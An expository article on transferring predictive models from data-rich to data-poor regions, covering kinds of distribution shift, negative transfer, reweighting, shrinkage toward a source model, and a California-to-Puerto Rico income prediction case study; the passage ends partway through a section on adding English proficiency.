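# Transferring a model from a data-rich region to a data-poor region: when source knowledge helps and when it misleads

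## What changes when a model moves between regions

Transfer learning uses data or a trained model from one setting to improve predictions in another, usually one where few records have a known outcome. Household surveys, river gauges and hospital records are plentiful in some regions and scarce in others, and people often need a model where they are scarce.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a model on 20,000 census records from California to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy dropped when they used it in Puerto Rico. The inputs, X, are entries such as schooling and occupation, and the outcome, or label, Y, is whether the person earns more than $50,000. California, which has abundant labels, is the source region, and Puerto Rico, where the predictions have to be good, is the target region.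 A target region typically has a few labels of its own, perhaps some dozens. Whether the source records add anything to those few labels depends on how the two regions differ.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

For the purposes of prediction a region is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. It splits into two factors:

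P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be split into P(X) P(Y|X), where P(X) describes the mix of people, fields or rivers in the region and P(Y|X) describes the outcomes that go with given inputs. A predictive model estimates P(Y|X). The split P(Y) P(X|Y) is equally valid, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends it for inferring a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms.

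Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between regions while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age, although the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. Under label shift, P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, potato blight is more common in a wet district than in a dry one, but a blighted field looks the same from the air in both. Under concept shift, also written Y|X-shift, P(Y|X) differs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States.

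The categories of shift overlap. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in every region. Where 10% of people are sick, a patient with the symptom has a 31% chance of being sick; where 30% are sick, the chance is 63%. This difference between regions is label shift, but it also changes P(Y|X). Authors also define concept shift differently. Wu and He (2024), in *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, define it as a change in the conditional distribution while the marginal distribution stays fixed. The looser definition, any change in P(Y|X), suits transfer between regions better because the mix of inputs nearly always changes too.

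### How an unrecorded variable produces concept shift

Sometimes the rule connecting inputs to outcomes differs between regions. US states set their own eligibility rules for food stamps, so one household can receive them while an identical household in another state does not. But concept shift can also arise when the causes work the same way everywhere.

Go back to the income model, with invented figures. Say that a graduate in a strong local labour market has an 80% chance of earning over $50,000 and a graduate in a weak one a 30% chance, in California and Puerto Rico alike. The census form has no entry for the strength of the labour market. If 80% of Californian graduates live in strong markets, the share above the threshold is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. If only 20% of Puerto Rican graduates do, the share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. The same recorded input now implies 70% in one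 place and 40% in the other. With U for the unrecorded variable, the general form is

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, U = u) P(U = u|X), summed over the values u.

Only the second term inside the sum differs between the two regions. If a model is trained without U, its predictions reflect the source region's mix of U.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the type of shift depends on how U is causally related to X and Y. If U affects only X, and X in turn affects Y, a change in the distribution of U causes only covariate shift. If U affects only Y, which then affects X, the result is label shift. If U affects both, all the types of shift can occur together even though P(X, Y|U) stays the same. In the paper's simulation, Y rose with X within every environment, but a linear regression on X alone, fitted to the merged data, found that Y fell as X rose. Adding summary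 statistics of each environment's inputs corrected the direction, and adding a recorded proxy for U improved predictions further.

Missing variables are probably why this problem is greater for census tables than for photographs, where the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to assign the label. Liu and colleagues conjecture this, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same explanation. It suggests finding out what the form omits and recording it, a remedy that has little to do with algorithms.

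### Negative transfer and the right comparison

Source data can do outright harm. The name for this is negative transfer, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace its study to experiments published in 2005. The formal definition came later, from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Let A be a learning method, S the source data, T the target data and ∅ no data at all, and let R be the expected error on new cases from the target region. Negative transfer occurs when

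R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)).

The negative transfer gap is a model's error in the target region when it is trained with the source data, minus its error there when it is trained without them. Only the presence of the source data changes, so a positive gap means they did harm. When the target data are just a few labelled records, the second error is that of a model trained on those records alone.

Whether to use a transferred model depends on how it compares with a model trained on the new region's data, not on how far its accuracy falls from its score at home. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of an employment model that reached 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The nine-point drop is a reason to investigate. But the West Virginia model is still the better one to use in Maryland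 if a model trained on the available Maryland labels would reach only 55%, and the worse one if the Maryland model would reach 65%.

Other baselines fail for less obvious reasons. If a transfer method does worse than the best possible method that uses only target data, the fault may lie in the method rather than the source data. Comparing the best method of each kind also fails, because a method with access to source data can always ignore them, which makes negative transfer impossible by definition. Liu and colleagues use relative regret, which is the source model's error in the target region divided by the lowest error any model of the same family achieves there, minus one. This is a good measure of how much the source model could improve, but someone with thirty labels can't find that best model, so relative regret isn't enough for them to choose a model.

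The number of target labels strongly affects whether source data helps, because more labels improve a model trained on target data alone. Wang and colleagues showed this using product photographs from Amazon as the source and camera pictures of similar objects as the target. They deliberately corrupted the source, giving each image a 70% chance of added distortion and, independently, a 70% chance of a randomly picked label. With no target labels, their transfer method scored only 21.3%, but that was 17.2 points better than the same method without the source. With the same source data and labels on half of the target training images, it scored 70.6%, which was 18.8 points worse than the target-only version. In a separate test on two image sets known to be similar, they distorted the images but left the labels alone, which amounts to covariate shift only. None of the three methods they report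 for that test suffered negative transfer.

Ideally, a method would use the source when it helps and fall back to target-only learning when it does not. Du, Koushik and colleagues (2016) stated this goal early, in *Transformation Function Based Methods for Model Shift*, and called such methods safe. Their own approach assumes some simple link between the regions. For instance, the target curve might be the source curve plus an offset. The plentiful source data can then be used to estimate the complicated curve, and the few target labels are needed only to estimate the offset. They include "ignore the source" among the candidate links and choose between candidates by error on held-back target labels. The fallback is therefore only as reliable as those labels, and with a dozen of them the method can easily choose the wrong candidate by chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that with no target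 labels, nobody can compute the gap.

### The available choices

Anyone with a large source and a small target has roughly these options:

- Direct transfer: use the source model in the target region unchanged.
- Target-only learning: train on the few target labels and discard the source.
- Pooling: merge the records of both regions and train one model, which the larger source will usually dominate.
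- Reweighting: train on source records, but count those that resemble the target's more heavily.
- Feature alignment: transform the inputs until the two regions' records look alike, then train a predictor on the transformed inputs.
- Fine-tuning: continue training the source model on the target labels.
- Shrinkage toward the source: fit a target model with a penalty on its distance from the source model, so that only strong local evidence moves it far.

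Reweighting deserves a closer look, because its arithmetic makes plain what it can and can't repair. The usual form is importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Each source record gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

the ratio of how common its inputs are in the two regions. If rural households make up 10% of the source sample and 50% of the target population, each rural record counts five times and each urban one about 0.56 times. In the weighted average of the model's errors, p_source(x) cancels and p_target(x) takes its place. The average now describes the target's mix of inputs.

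Reweighted source data still describe the source's outcomes. In the invented income example, graduates with the same recorded inputs all receive the same weight, so no choice of w(x) can lower the share of them above the threshold from 70% to Puerto Rico's 40%. Importance weighting of this kind corrects only covariate shift. Label shift needs a weight that depends on the outcome alone, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains.

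Even under covariate shift, a few source records with very large weights can dominate the fit, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that reweighting can be unstable in finite samples. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces variance but only partly corrects the shift. If the target contains groups of inputs that are absent from the source, there are no records to reweight, and Cai and colleagues advise collecting labels for those groups.

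Feature alignment has a similar weakness. It can give a source record and a target record the same representation even though their outcomes follow different rules, which Wang and colleagues identify as a route to negative transfer. In Wu and He's summary of the theory, the error in the target is at most the error in the source plus a distance between the regions and a remainder. When the target has no labels, the distance can cover only the inputs. Two regions with identical inputs may still be poor sources for each other, because any difference in how inputs map to outcomes falls into the remainder, which can't be measured without target labels.

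### Measuring success in a region the model has not seen

Two measures recur in the literature. For yes-or-no outcomes it is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For quantities it is R², the share of outcome variance that the model explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean of actual)²

Below zero, the model does worse than predicting the test set's own mean for every case.

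R² and AUROC react differently to a change of region. If the actual values are 2, 3 and 4 and the model predicts 5, 6 and 7, the order is perfect, but R² is 1 − 27/2 = −12.5. R² also depends on how much the actual values vary in the test region, so the same typical error gives a lower R² in a uniform region than in a diverse one. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding ten points to every predicted risk doesn't change it. A model can therefore keep a high AUROC in a new region even when every probability it gives is too high.

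The choice of test cases can matter more than the choice of measure. The standard procedure, cross-validation, divides the records at random into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. If the records come from several regions, each region appears in both the training and test data, so the score measures how well the model predicts new records from regions it was trained on.

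Random cross-validation can overstate how well a model will predict in a new region. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite, climate and terrain data, using inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries. Random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53. When they grouped the same data into 44 geographical clusters and held out whole clusters, R² fell to 0.14, and the typical error was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 they got by predicting the training average everywhere. For test points more than 100 km from any training data, R² was practically zero. A model given only map coordinates did about as well as the full one. The satellite and climate inputs had mostly served to identify the location, which does not help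 the model predict biomass in a new one.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a general rule for medical data that the unit held out must be whatever will be new when the model is used. Data from several hospitals can't support a claim about a new hospital unless whole hospitals are kept out of training. Repeating a random split many times makes the estimate more stable but doesn't correct it. Leaving out one region at a time avoids this problem, but with only four or five regions the estimate is very uncertain.

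Leaving out whole areas is not the right test for every purpose. *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* (2026) argues against it when the aim is to improve estimates for areas that already have survey data, because it then measures extrapolation, which is not the goal. The same reasoning applies to a model fine-tuned on target labels. The appropriate test trains the model on some of those labels and scores it on others from the same region, so a few dozen labels have to be split between training and testing.

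## A constructed example: estimating one number in two regions

In the simplest transfer problem, the model has no inputs and estimates only an average outcome. Suppose a statistics office wants to estimate average weekly household spending on food in a region, and has interviewed n households there. Spending varies across households with variance σ². The office also has the average for a neighbouring source region, based on so many interviews that it is practically exact, but households in that region spend δ more on average. All the figures in this example are invented.

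### The break-even number of labels

The average of the n target interviews is right in expectation but varies from sample to sample. Its expected squared error is σ²/n. Direct transfer means reporting the source average unchanged, and its squared error is δ² however many target households the office interviews. The two errors are equal at

n = σ²/δ².

With fewer labels than this, the source average is the better estimate. With more, the target average is.

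A mixture can beat both. Give the source average a weight w and the target average the remaining 1 − w. The source pulls the mixture off by wδ, and the target average contributes a variance of (1 − w)²σ²/n, so

squared error = w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n.

This is lowest at w = (σ²/n) / (δ² + σ²/n), where it equals

δ²(σ²/n) / (δ² + σ²/n).

If σ is $10 and δ is $2, break-even is 100/4 = 25 interviews. With 10 interviews, the squared error is 10 for the target average, 4 for the source average and about 2.9 for the best mixture, which gives the source 71% of the weight. With 100 interviews, the errors are 1, 4 and 0.8, and the best mixture gives the source 20% of the weight.

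The error of the best mixture can be rewritten as σ²/(n + σ²/δ²). Here σ²/δ² is 25, so the error equals that of a target-only average of n + 25 interviews, and the source is equivalent to 25 extra interviews whatever n is. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) derived this limit in *Data enriched linear regression* while working on a problem at Google, which had a small panel of randomly sampled consumers and a potentially much larger panel of volunteers. They stress that the gain adds to the sample instead of multiplying it. Twenty-five extra interviews more than triple a sample of 10 but add only 2.5% to a sample of 1,000.

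Concept shift caps the source's value, so in the food example even a million source interviews are worth only 25 target interviews. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, study covariate shift instead, where both regions share the same smooth curve. If the target's inputs fill only d of the source's D dimensions, N source labels are worth roughly N^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) target labels, where β measures how smooth the curve is. With β = 1, d = 1 and D = 3, 10,000 source labels are worth about 250 target labels, up to a constant factor, and a million are worth about 4,000.

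### Merging the two files

Now suppose that the office has 100 target interviews and 10,000 source interviews, and an analyst merges the files and takes the overall average. Every interview counts equally, so the source gets 99% of the weight. The squared error is

(10,000/10,100)² × 4 + 100/10,100 ≈ 3.9,

nearly four times the target-only error of 1. This is negative transfer, and the weighting causes it. The same two files, with 20% of the weight on the source, give an error of 0.8. To get that weighting, the analyst would have to count each source interview as about 1/400 of a target interview.

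Adding only part of the source file doesn't help much. If all interviews are weighted equally, adding m source interviews to the 100 target interviews lowers the error only if m is below σ²/(δ² − σ²/n), which is 33 here. Adding about 14 is best, but this lowers the error only from 1 to 0.94. If the office had fewer than 25 target interviews, adding any number of source interviews would lower the error. With 10 target interviews, adding all 10,000 source interviews cuts the error from 10 to 4, whereas with 100 it makes the estimate worse.

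The error of the merged average also has no upper limit, because it grows with the square of δ. Chen and colleagues rule out plain pooling for this reason, even though it did almost as well as the ideal weighting in their simulations when the two populations agreed.

### The bias is unknown

So far we have assumed that the office knows δ. If it did, it could subtract $2 from the source average and stop interviewing. In practice it sees only D, the gap between the two averages, which has all the sampling error of the target average and so a standard error of σ/√n. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, make the general point that when the two estimates are independent, measuring the bias is at least as hard as measuring the original quantity.

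A bias of $2 equals two standard errors when σ/√n is $1, which takes 100 interviews, four times the break-even number. Even then, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the bias only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes nearly 200 interviews, and with that many, the source data can add little to the estimate.

Collecting more labels doesn't solve this problem. At any n, the source and target averages are equally accurate when the bias is σ/√n, which is also the standard error of D, the measured bias. The n interviews alone therefore can't establish with 95% confidence that the source average is more accurate.

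Testing whether the bias is exactly zero is therefore unhelpful, because the test misses harmful biases in a small sample and flags trivial ones in a very large sample. *Testing relevant difference in high-dimensional linear regression with applications to detect transferability* (2025) recommends testing whether the difference between the source and target coefficients exceeds a size that matters. This is the right test, but the analyst has to choose that size, and the arithmetic above suggests it should shrink as the target sample grows.

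A small weight on the source is much easier to justify than a full switch. The error formula implies that a mixture with weight w on the source beats the target average whenever δ² is below (2 − w)/w times σ²/n. Using the source alone (w = 1) therefore lowers the error only if the bias is below one standard error, while a 20% weight lowers it for any bias below three standard errors. With 10 interviews, a fixed 20% weight would lower the error from 10 to 6.6, and it would still do no harm if the bias were $9 instead of $2.

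### What an estimated weight costs

The office could also use the data to set the weight. The obvious way is to replace δ² with D² in the formula for the best w. Another is to test whether D differs from zero, then use the source average if the test detects no difference and the target average otherwise. The expected squared errors below assume normally distributed spending and a known σ.

| Method | 10 labels | 25 labels | 100 labels |
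|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Direct transfer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pooling with 10,000 source labels | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Best mixture, δ known | 2.9 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Weight estimated from D | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Test at the 5% level, then choose | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

The estimated weight achieves a little over half of the possible gain with 10 labels, but with 100 it is worse than ignoring the source. The test does worse than the estimated weight at every size shown, and at 25 labels it is worse than either average it chooses between. It switches to the target average only when that average is far from the source's, often because the interviews happened to reach unusual households.

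For a single normally distributed quantity, no estimator beats the target average at every possible bias, a result that Oberst and colleagues trace to Charles Stein's work in 1956. But they prove that the estimated weight used here limits the error to 2.25 times the target-only error, whatever the bias, if the two estimates are independent and their variances are known. When the bias is very large, D is too, so the weight falls to nearly zero and the error returns to the target-only level.

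In their simulations with equally noisy source and target estimates, most of the methods did worst at intermediate biases, three to five times the target's standard error. Biases of that size add real error but are still hard to tell from noise. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 target and 1,000 source observations and ranked the data-driven methods by their worst case. The estimated weight came first, cross-validation came in between, and test-then-pool came last, although it recovered fastest once the bias became large.

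Knowledge from outside the sample can help here. Oberst and colleagues advise simulating a range of plausible biases before combining data. They did this for a blood-pressure trial of 9,361 patients, adding 100,000 simulated patients from ordinary practice whose treatment depended partly on an unrecorded illness. The combination did better than the trial alone when that dependence was below 1 on the log-odds scale, and otherwise performed about the same. A doctor may have a view on whether the dependence is that strong, but the trial data alone provide little evidence about it.

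### When shrinkage is guaranteed to help on average

The situation improves if the office is estimating several averages at once. Suppose it needs p district averages, each from n interviews, and has a source average for each. Write s² for σ²/n and D₁, …, Dₚ for the measured gaps. The James–Stein estimator moves every district toward its source by the same fraction,

(p − 2)s² / (D₁² + … + Dₚ²).

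If p is at least three, the expected squared error summed over the districts is lower than the target-only total, no matter how large the biases are. The guarantee requires independent, normally distributed errors with a known common variance.

Pooling works because the districts together provide more evidence about how far the source can be trusted. Suppose there are ten districts, with σ = $10 and a true bias of $2 in each. With 10 interviews per district, the average squared error is at most about 4.7, compared with 10 for target-only estimation and 6.1 for the single region with an estimated weight. With 100 interviews per district, it is at most 0.87, compared with 1 for target-only estimation and up to 1.2 for the single region. Pooling the evidence about bias therefore turns a loss relative to target-only estimation into a small gain.

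The guarantee covers the total, not each district. If nine districts match their source and the tenth is very different, the nine keep the shared fraction high, which pulls the tenth's estimate toward a figure that is wrong for it. Oberst and colleagues note that shrinkage does not dominate the target-only estimate for any individual component. An office that has to publish a reliable figure for one district therefore can't rely on a guarantee about the total.

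Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for regression. A weighted average of the source and target coefficients has a lower expected prediction error than the target regression alone if the noise is normal, the model has at least five coefficients, and there are at least ten more target labels than coefficients. This holds at every level of bias, although the gain is smallest when the bias is large. With five coefficients, the condition requires at least 15 target labels, which many data-poor regions can provide.

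### Shrinking a regression toward the source

With inputs in the model, the source supplies a vector of coefficients, β_source, instead of an average. Shrinkage toward the source chooses the target coefficients β that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ‖β − β_source‖²,

where the sum runs over the target labels. The second term is a ridge penalty, meaning a squared distance multiplied by a strength λ. At λ = 0 the source has no effect, and as λ grows the solution approaches direct transfer. Writing X for the table of target inputs and I for the identity matrix, the solution is

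β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λβ_source).

The estimate depends mainly on the local labels in directions where the target inputs vary a lot, because XᵀX is large there, and stays near the source estimate in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

The food example is the special case with one coefficient and no inputs. In this case, the penalty gives the source a weight of λ/(n + λ). The best λ is σ²/δ² = 25, which has the same effect as adding 25 interviews that all returned the source average. Feng and Tian (2024) work through the same case in *Lecture 4*, with the loss averaged over labels, and conclude that no single λ suits every problem because the right value depends on the unknown distance between the regions.

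They also give a version for source models that aren't linear. It leaves the source model's predictions as they are and fits a penalised linear correction to them, so the source can be a black box. Another variant penalises the distance itself instead of its square. In the one-number case, the estimate then equals the source average whenever the target average is within λ of it, and otherwise equals the target average moved by λ toward the source. With λ set to a suitable multiple of 1/√n, its error is within a constant factor of the better of the two averages, and no one has to know δ. Constant factors matter with a few dozen labels, however. (Applied to several coefficients separately, a penalty on absolute differences suits regions that differ in only a few of them, an idea that the method Trans-Lasso uses.)

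Analysts usually set λ by K-fold cross-validation on the target labels, keeping the value with the lowest average error on the held-out parts. They never score on source records, because the aim is to predict well in the target region.

For a single average, Chen and colleagues worked out which weight this procedure tends to pick. The weight on the target average centres on

(D² − v) / (D² + v/(K − 1)), where v = σ²/(n − 1),

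and they raise it to the target's share of the pooled records if it falls below that. With 10 interviews and K = 5, v is 11.1. Suppose D happens to equal the true bias of $2. The formula gives a negative number, and the office ends up using practically nothing but the source. If D comes out at $6, which is well within the range of chance, the target gets 64% of the weight. The ideal is 29% in both cases.

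In the invented example, cross-validation would give almost no weight to the 10 local interviews about six times in ten. With 100 interviews, where the ideal weight on the target is 80%, it would still do so about one time in six. Using fewer, larger parts makes the procedure put more weight on the source. *Data enriched linear regression* prefers a formula called AICc, which avoids splitting the labels by scoring each λ on its fit plus a penalty for model complexity. In the paper's one-number simulation, AICc performed almost identically to leaving out one label at a time, so it saves computation but doesn't fix the instability.

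In larger samples, a well-chosen λ can reduce error substantially. In simulations with 1,000 target and 10,000 source records and five or ten coefficients, target-only regression had 3.2 to 4.8 times the error of the ideal penalty when the two regions followed the same rule. Choosing λ by AICc reduced that ratio to between 1.15 and 1.41. When the regions differed greatly, the loss compared with the ideal was small. But few data-poor regions have 1,000 labels, and the choice of λ is most erratic in small samples, where source data could help most.

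### Deciding whether to transfer at all

Several recent papers estimate whether to use a source. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) estimates how many source records to add to the target file at equal weight. That number was 14 in the food example. For linear models, the method estimates the gain from adding a batch of source records, which is the target-only error minus the error after adding the batch. It keeps adding batches while the estimated gain, minus a margin for uncertainty, is positive. With several sources, it can add the most promising batch each time.

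In synthetic tests with 50 coefficients, the method borrowed heavily from similar sources, stopped borrowing from distant ones, and never did worse than target-only regression. But on two real datasets, it and most competing methods performed about the same as target-only regression. The benefit there was mainly avoiding the damage that indiscriminate pooling can do.

To limit the chance of wrongly accepting a source to 5%, the paper's formal test subtracts a margin of about 4.4 standard errors from the estimated gain. In the experiments the margin is 0.01, because the authors consider the formal test too conservative in finite samples. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the rule that produced the good results, which relies almost entirely on the point estimate. The method also sets aside about 50 target samples to calibrate the decision. In the food example, an office with 50 labels would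 already be past break-even.

These conclusions also depend on the baseline. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) compares transfer with optimally tuned ridge regression on target data alone. That baseline is the best any target-only method can do when inputs and coefficients are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, as the paper assumes. The paper derives a noise level above which its transfer method can't beat the baseline, however large the pretrained models are. This threshold rises with the number of models, so transfer from several mediocre sources may beat the baseline even when transfer from one would not.

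A Bayesian analyst can avoid a single yes-or-no decision. Wycoff, Arab and Singh (2026), in *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior*, give each source an indicator that is 1 if the source informs the target and 0 if it doesn't, and average the predictions over the probable settings. For one source and large samples, the odds of inclusion are approximately

(‖β_target‖ / ‖β_target − β_source‖)^(P+1),

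where P is the number of coefficients and ‖·‖ here adds up absolute values. A source half as far from the target as zero is, with ten coefficients, gets odds of about 2,000 to 1. The comparison is with shrinking toward zero, so high odds mean that the source is a better starting point than nothing. They don't mean that the source's own predictions would beat a target-only model. On genetic data the approach predicted better than existing methods, particularly when the sources themselves were small, but took more computation.

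The same paper gives an exception to the advice against pooling. In each of two sources, the outcome falls as the input rises, but one source has higher values of both, so a line through the pooled data slopes upward. The target contains cases from both clusters, and its slope is also upward. Averaging the two sources' coefficients would therefore give the wrong sign, while pooling their records gives the right one. Pooling had the opposite effect in Reddy and colleagues' simulation, where it reversed a slope that was correct within every environment. Whether pooling helps depends on whether the target resembles one environment or the mixture.

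All the methods so far assume one relationship between the regions. But δ could be zero in the towns and $4 in the countryside, which averages $2 if half the households live in each. A single weight would then borrow too little in the towns and too much in the countryside. Halconruy, Bobbia and Lejamtel (2026), in *Tessellation Localized Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, divide the input space into cells and fit a separate correction in each, of the form

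target prediction = a × (source prediction − source prediction at the cell's centre) + b.

This extends the idea of estimating an offset from the source by adding a slope and letting both values vary by place. Half of the target labels are used to fit the corrections, and the other half are used to choose the division into cells. With 100 labels and four cells, each cell would have about 12 labels for estimating its a and b.

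## Predicting income: from California to Puerto Rico

In the food example, the gap between the regions was a given number. With real data, an analyst sees only that a model does worse in the new place and has to work out why. Liu and colleagues did this for the Californian income model described at the start. Its nine inputs include age, sex, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The records come from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The study included only people over 16 who usually worked at least an hour a week and had earned at least $100.

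They trained the model with XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The model classified 81.7% of other Californians correctly, but only 71.4% of Puerto Ricans. Their benchmark, WhyShift, makes the same comparison for other tasks and regions.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

The method for explaining the drop comes from Cai and colleagues, who call it DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. It starts from a simple obstacle. To see whether the same inputs lead to different outcomes in two regions, one needs inputs that occur in both. DISDE therefore compares the regions on an artificial population whose inputs are common in each. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of inputs x in the source and the target, the shared frequency is

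s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is small whenever either p(x) or q(x) is small.

Nobody can interview this shared population, but reweighting the real records imitates it. A source record needs a weight proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). In an equal mixture of the two files, that is the probability that a record with inputs x came from the target, and an ordinary classifier can estimate it. The whole procedure has four steps:

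1. Train a "domain classifier" to guess from the inputs alone which region each record came from.
2. Weight each source record by the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target record by the probability that it came from the source, with a correction if the files differ in size.
3. Compute the source model's average error on the source records, the weighted source records, the weighted target records and the target records.
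4. Subtract each average from the next.

An invented example shows what the differences mean. Clerks make up 80% of workers in the source and 20% in the target, and the rest are farmers. The shared population is then half clerks and half farmers. Suppose the source model misclassifies 10% of clerks and 30% of farmers in the source, but 20% of clerks and 40% of farmers in the target. The four averages are then 14%, 20%, 30% and 36%.

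The error rises from 14% to 20% because farmers, who were already hard to classify in the source data, make up a larger share of the population. Reweighting the source data may help with that. From 20% to 30%, the mix of workers stays the same and only the outcomes change, so 10 of the 22 points are due to concept shift, which calls for target labels or new variables. The last rise, to 36%, comes from people whose inputs are more common in the target than in the shared population, and can be addressed by collecting labels for them.

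Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on employment models whose flaws they had introduced themselves. They had left education out of the West Virginia model from the first section, which produces concept shift because Marylanders tend to have more schooling. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the loss to concept shift, and retraining the model with education included raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed the loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on a sample covering all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were over-represented but older people were still included, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

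They also used DISDE to examine a case where feature alignment failed. The task was to classify land use in satellite images. The source was older images, and the target was newer images from a different mix of world regions. Alignment reduced the loss due to differences in the inputs, as intended. But concept shift on the aligned features grew, and the aligned model did no better on the target than a model trained in the ordinary way.

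DISDE has three limitations. It needs enough target labels to evaluate a model, though not enough to train one. It measures concept shift by its effect on one model's performance, so a shift that makes outcomes easier to predict counts as a gain. Because it compares people with the same recorded inputs, it also counts label shift as concept shift to the extent that label shift changes P(Y|X).

### What went wrong in Puerto Rico

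DISDE attributed 89% of the California model's 10.3-point drop, or about nine points, to concept shift. Differences in the mix of people explained only about one point.

Judging from the study's summary of the data, most of the model's errors in Puerto Rico seem to have been overestimates of income. In California, 41.1% of the people in the dataset earned more than $50,000, but in Puerto Rico only 10.6% did. The model was wrong about 28.6% of Puerto Ricans. Even if it had missed every high earner there, that would account for only 10.6 percentage points, so at least 18 points of the error must come from people it wrongly placed above the threshold.

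A rule that answers "no" for everyone would be right 89.4% of the time in Puerto Rico, 18 percentage points more than the California model. Thirty local labels would probably be enough to suggest that rule, since about 27 would be below the threshold. But the rule can't identify any high earners, and the California model might still rank Puerto Ricans fairly well by income. Accuracy doesn't measure how well it ranks them, because accuracy depends on the model's cutoff between yes and no.

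Other scores in the benchmark fit this reading. Liu and colleagues tested two methods that give the two income classes equal importance during training, which pushes a model trained in California toward predicting more high incomes. These methods scored 64.9% and 65.9% in Puerto Rico, while ordinary XGBoost scored 71.7% in the same comparison.

### Finding the people for whom the regions differ

The 89% is an overall share, so the analyst still needs to find which people the model gets wrong because of concept shift. Liu and colleagues propose a way to do this that reuses the DISDE weights. They fit one income model to the weighted source records and another to the weighted target records. For each person in either file, they take the absolute difference between the two models' predictions. They then fit a shallow decision tree to predict this difference from the inputs, and its branches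 give readable rules for the groups where the difference is large. The weights keep the comparison to people who are reasonably common in both places, so that both models have data to learn from.

With XGBoost as the income model, the tree picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. With a neural network, it picked out college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35 hours a week in any occupation. The two rules agree on education, sex and full-time work, so those parts are more reliable. A model trained in California might well predict that such people earn over $50,000.

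The procedure needs a good target model, which a data-poor region lacks. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 Puerto Rican records. They found that XGBoost easily overfitted when target samples were small, and instead used a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees. For very small samples, they suggest skipping the target model and looking for groups where the source model's errors are large, but they leave that for future work. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by first looking for any subgroup with an unacceptably large loss, then for the variables whose shifts explain that loss.

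### 250 well-chosen labels

Researchers can use such a description to decide whom to interview. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican records to the 20,000 Californian ones, choosing them at random from either the whole territory or the group that the tree had identified. They tested five methods: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost and a similar tree method called LightGBM. Records from the identified group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the same number from the whole territory. The advantage was similar with 100, 200 and 300 records.

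Targeting may have helped partly because the study merged the files without giving local records extra weight. When 250 local records are chosen at random, the source records outnumber them in almost every group. Concentrating them in one group gives them a much larger share of the records there. A method that gave local labels more weight might gain less from targeting, but the study didn't test one.

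The comparison also doesn't count the labels used to find the group. A survey team with thousands of local records could train a local model on them, while a team with only 250 would struggle to find the group. Zeng, Liu and colleagues later worked with 32 local labels per state, which is closer to what many data-poor regions have. If local knowledge provides a rough description of the group, however, targeting it requires no extra labels.

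### Adding English proficiency

The description also suggested a missing variable. Professional jobs of this kind usually require good communication, and the main language is Spanish in Puerto Rico and English in California. The survey included a question about how well people spoke English, but the income dataset omitted the answers, so Liu and colleagues added them from the survey.

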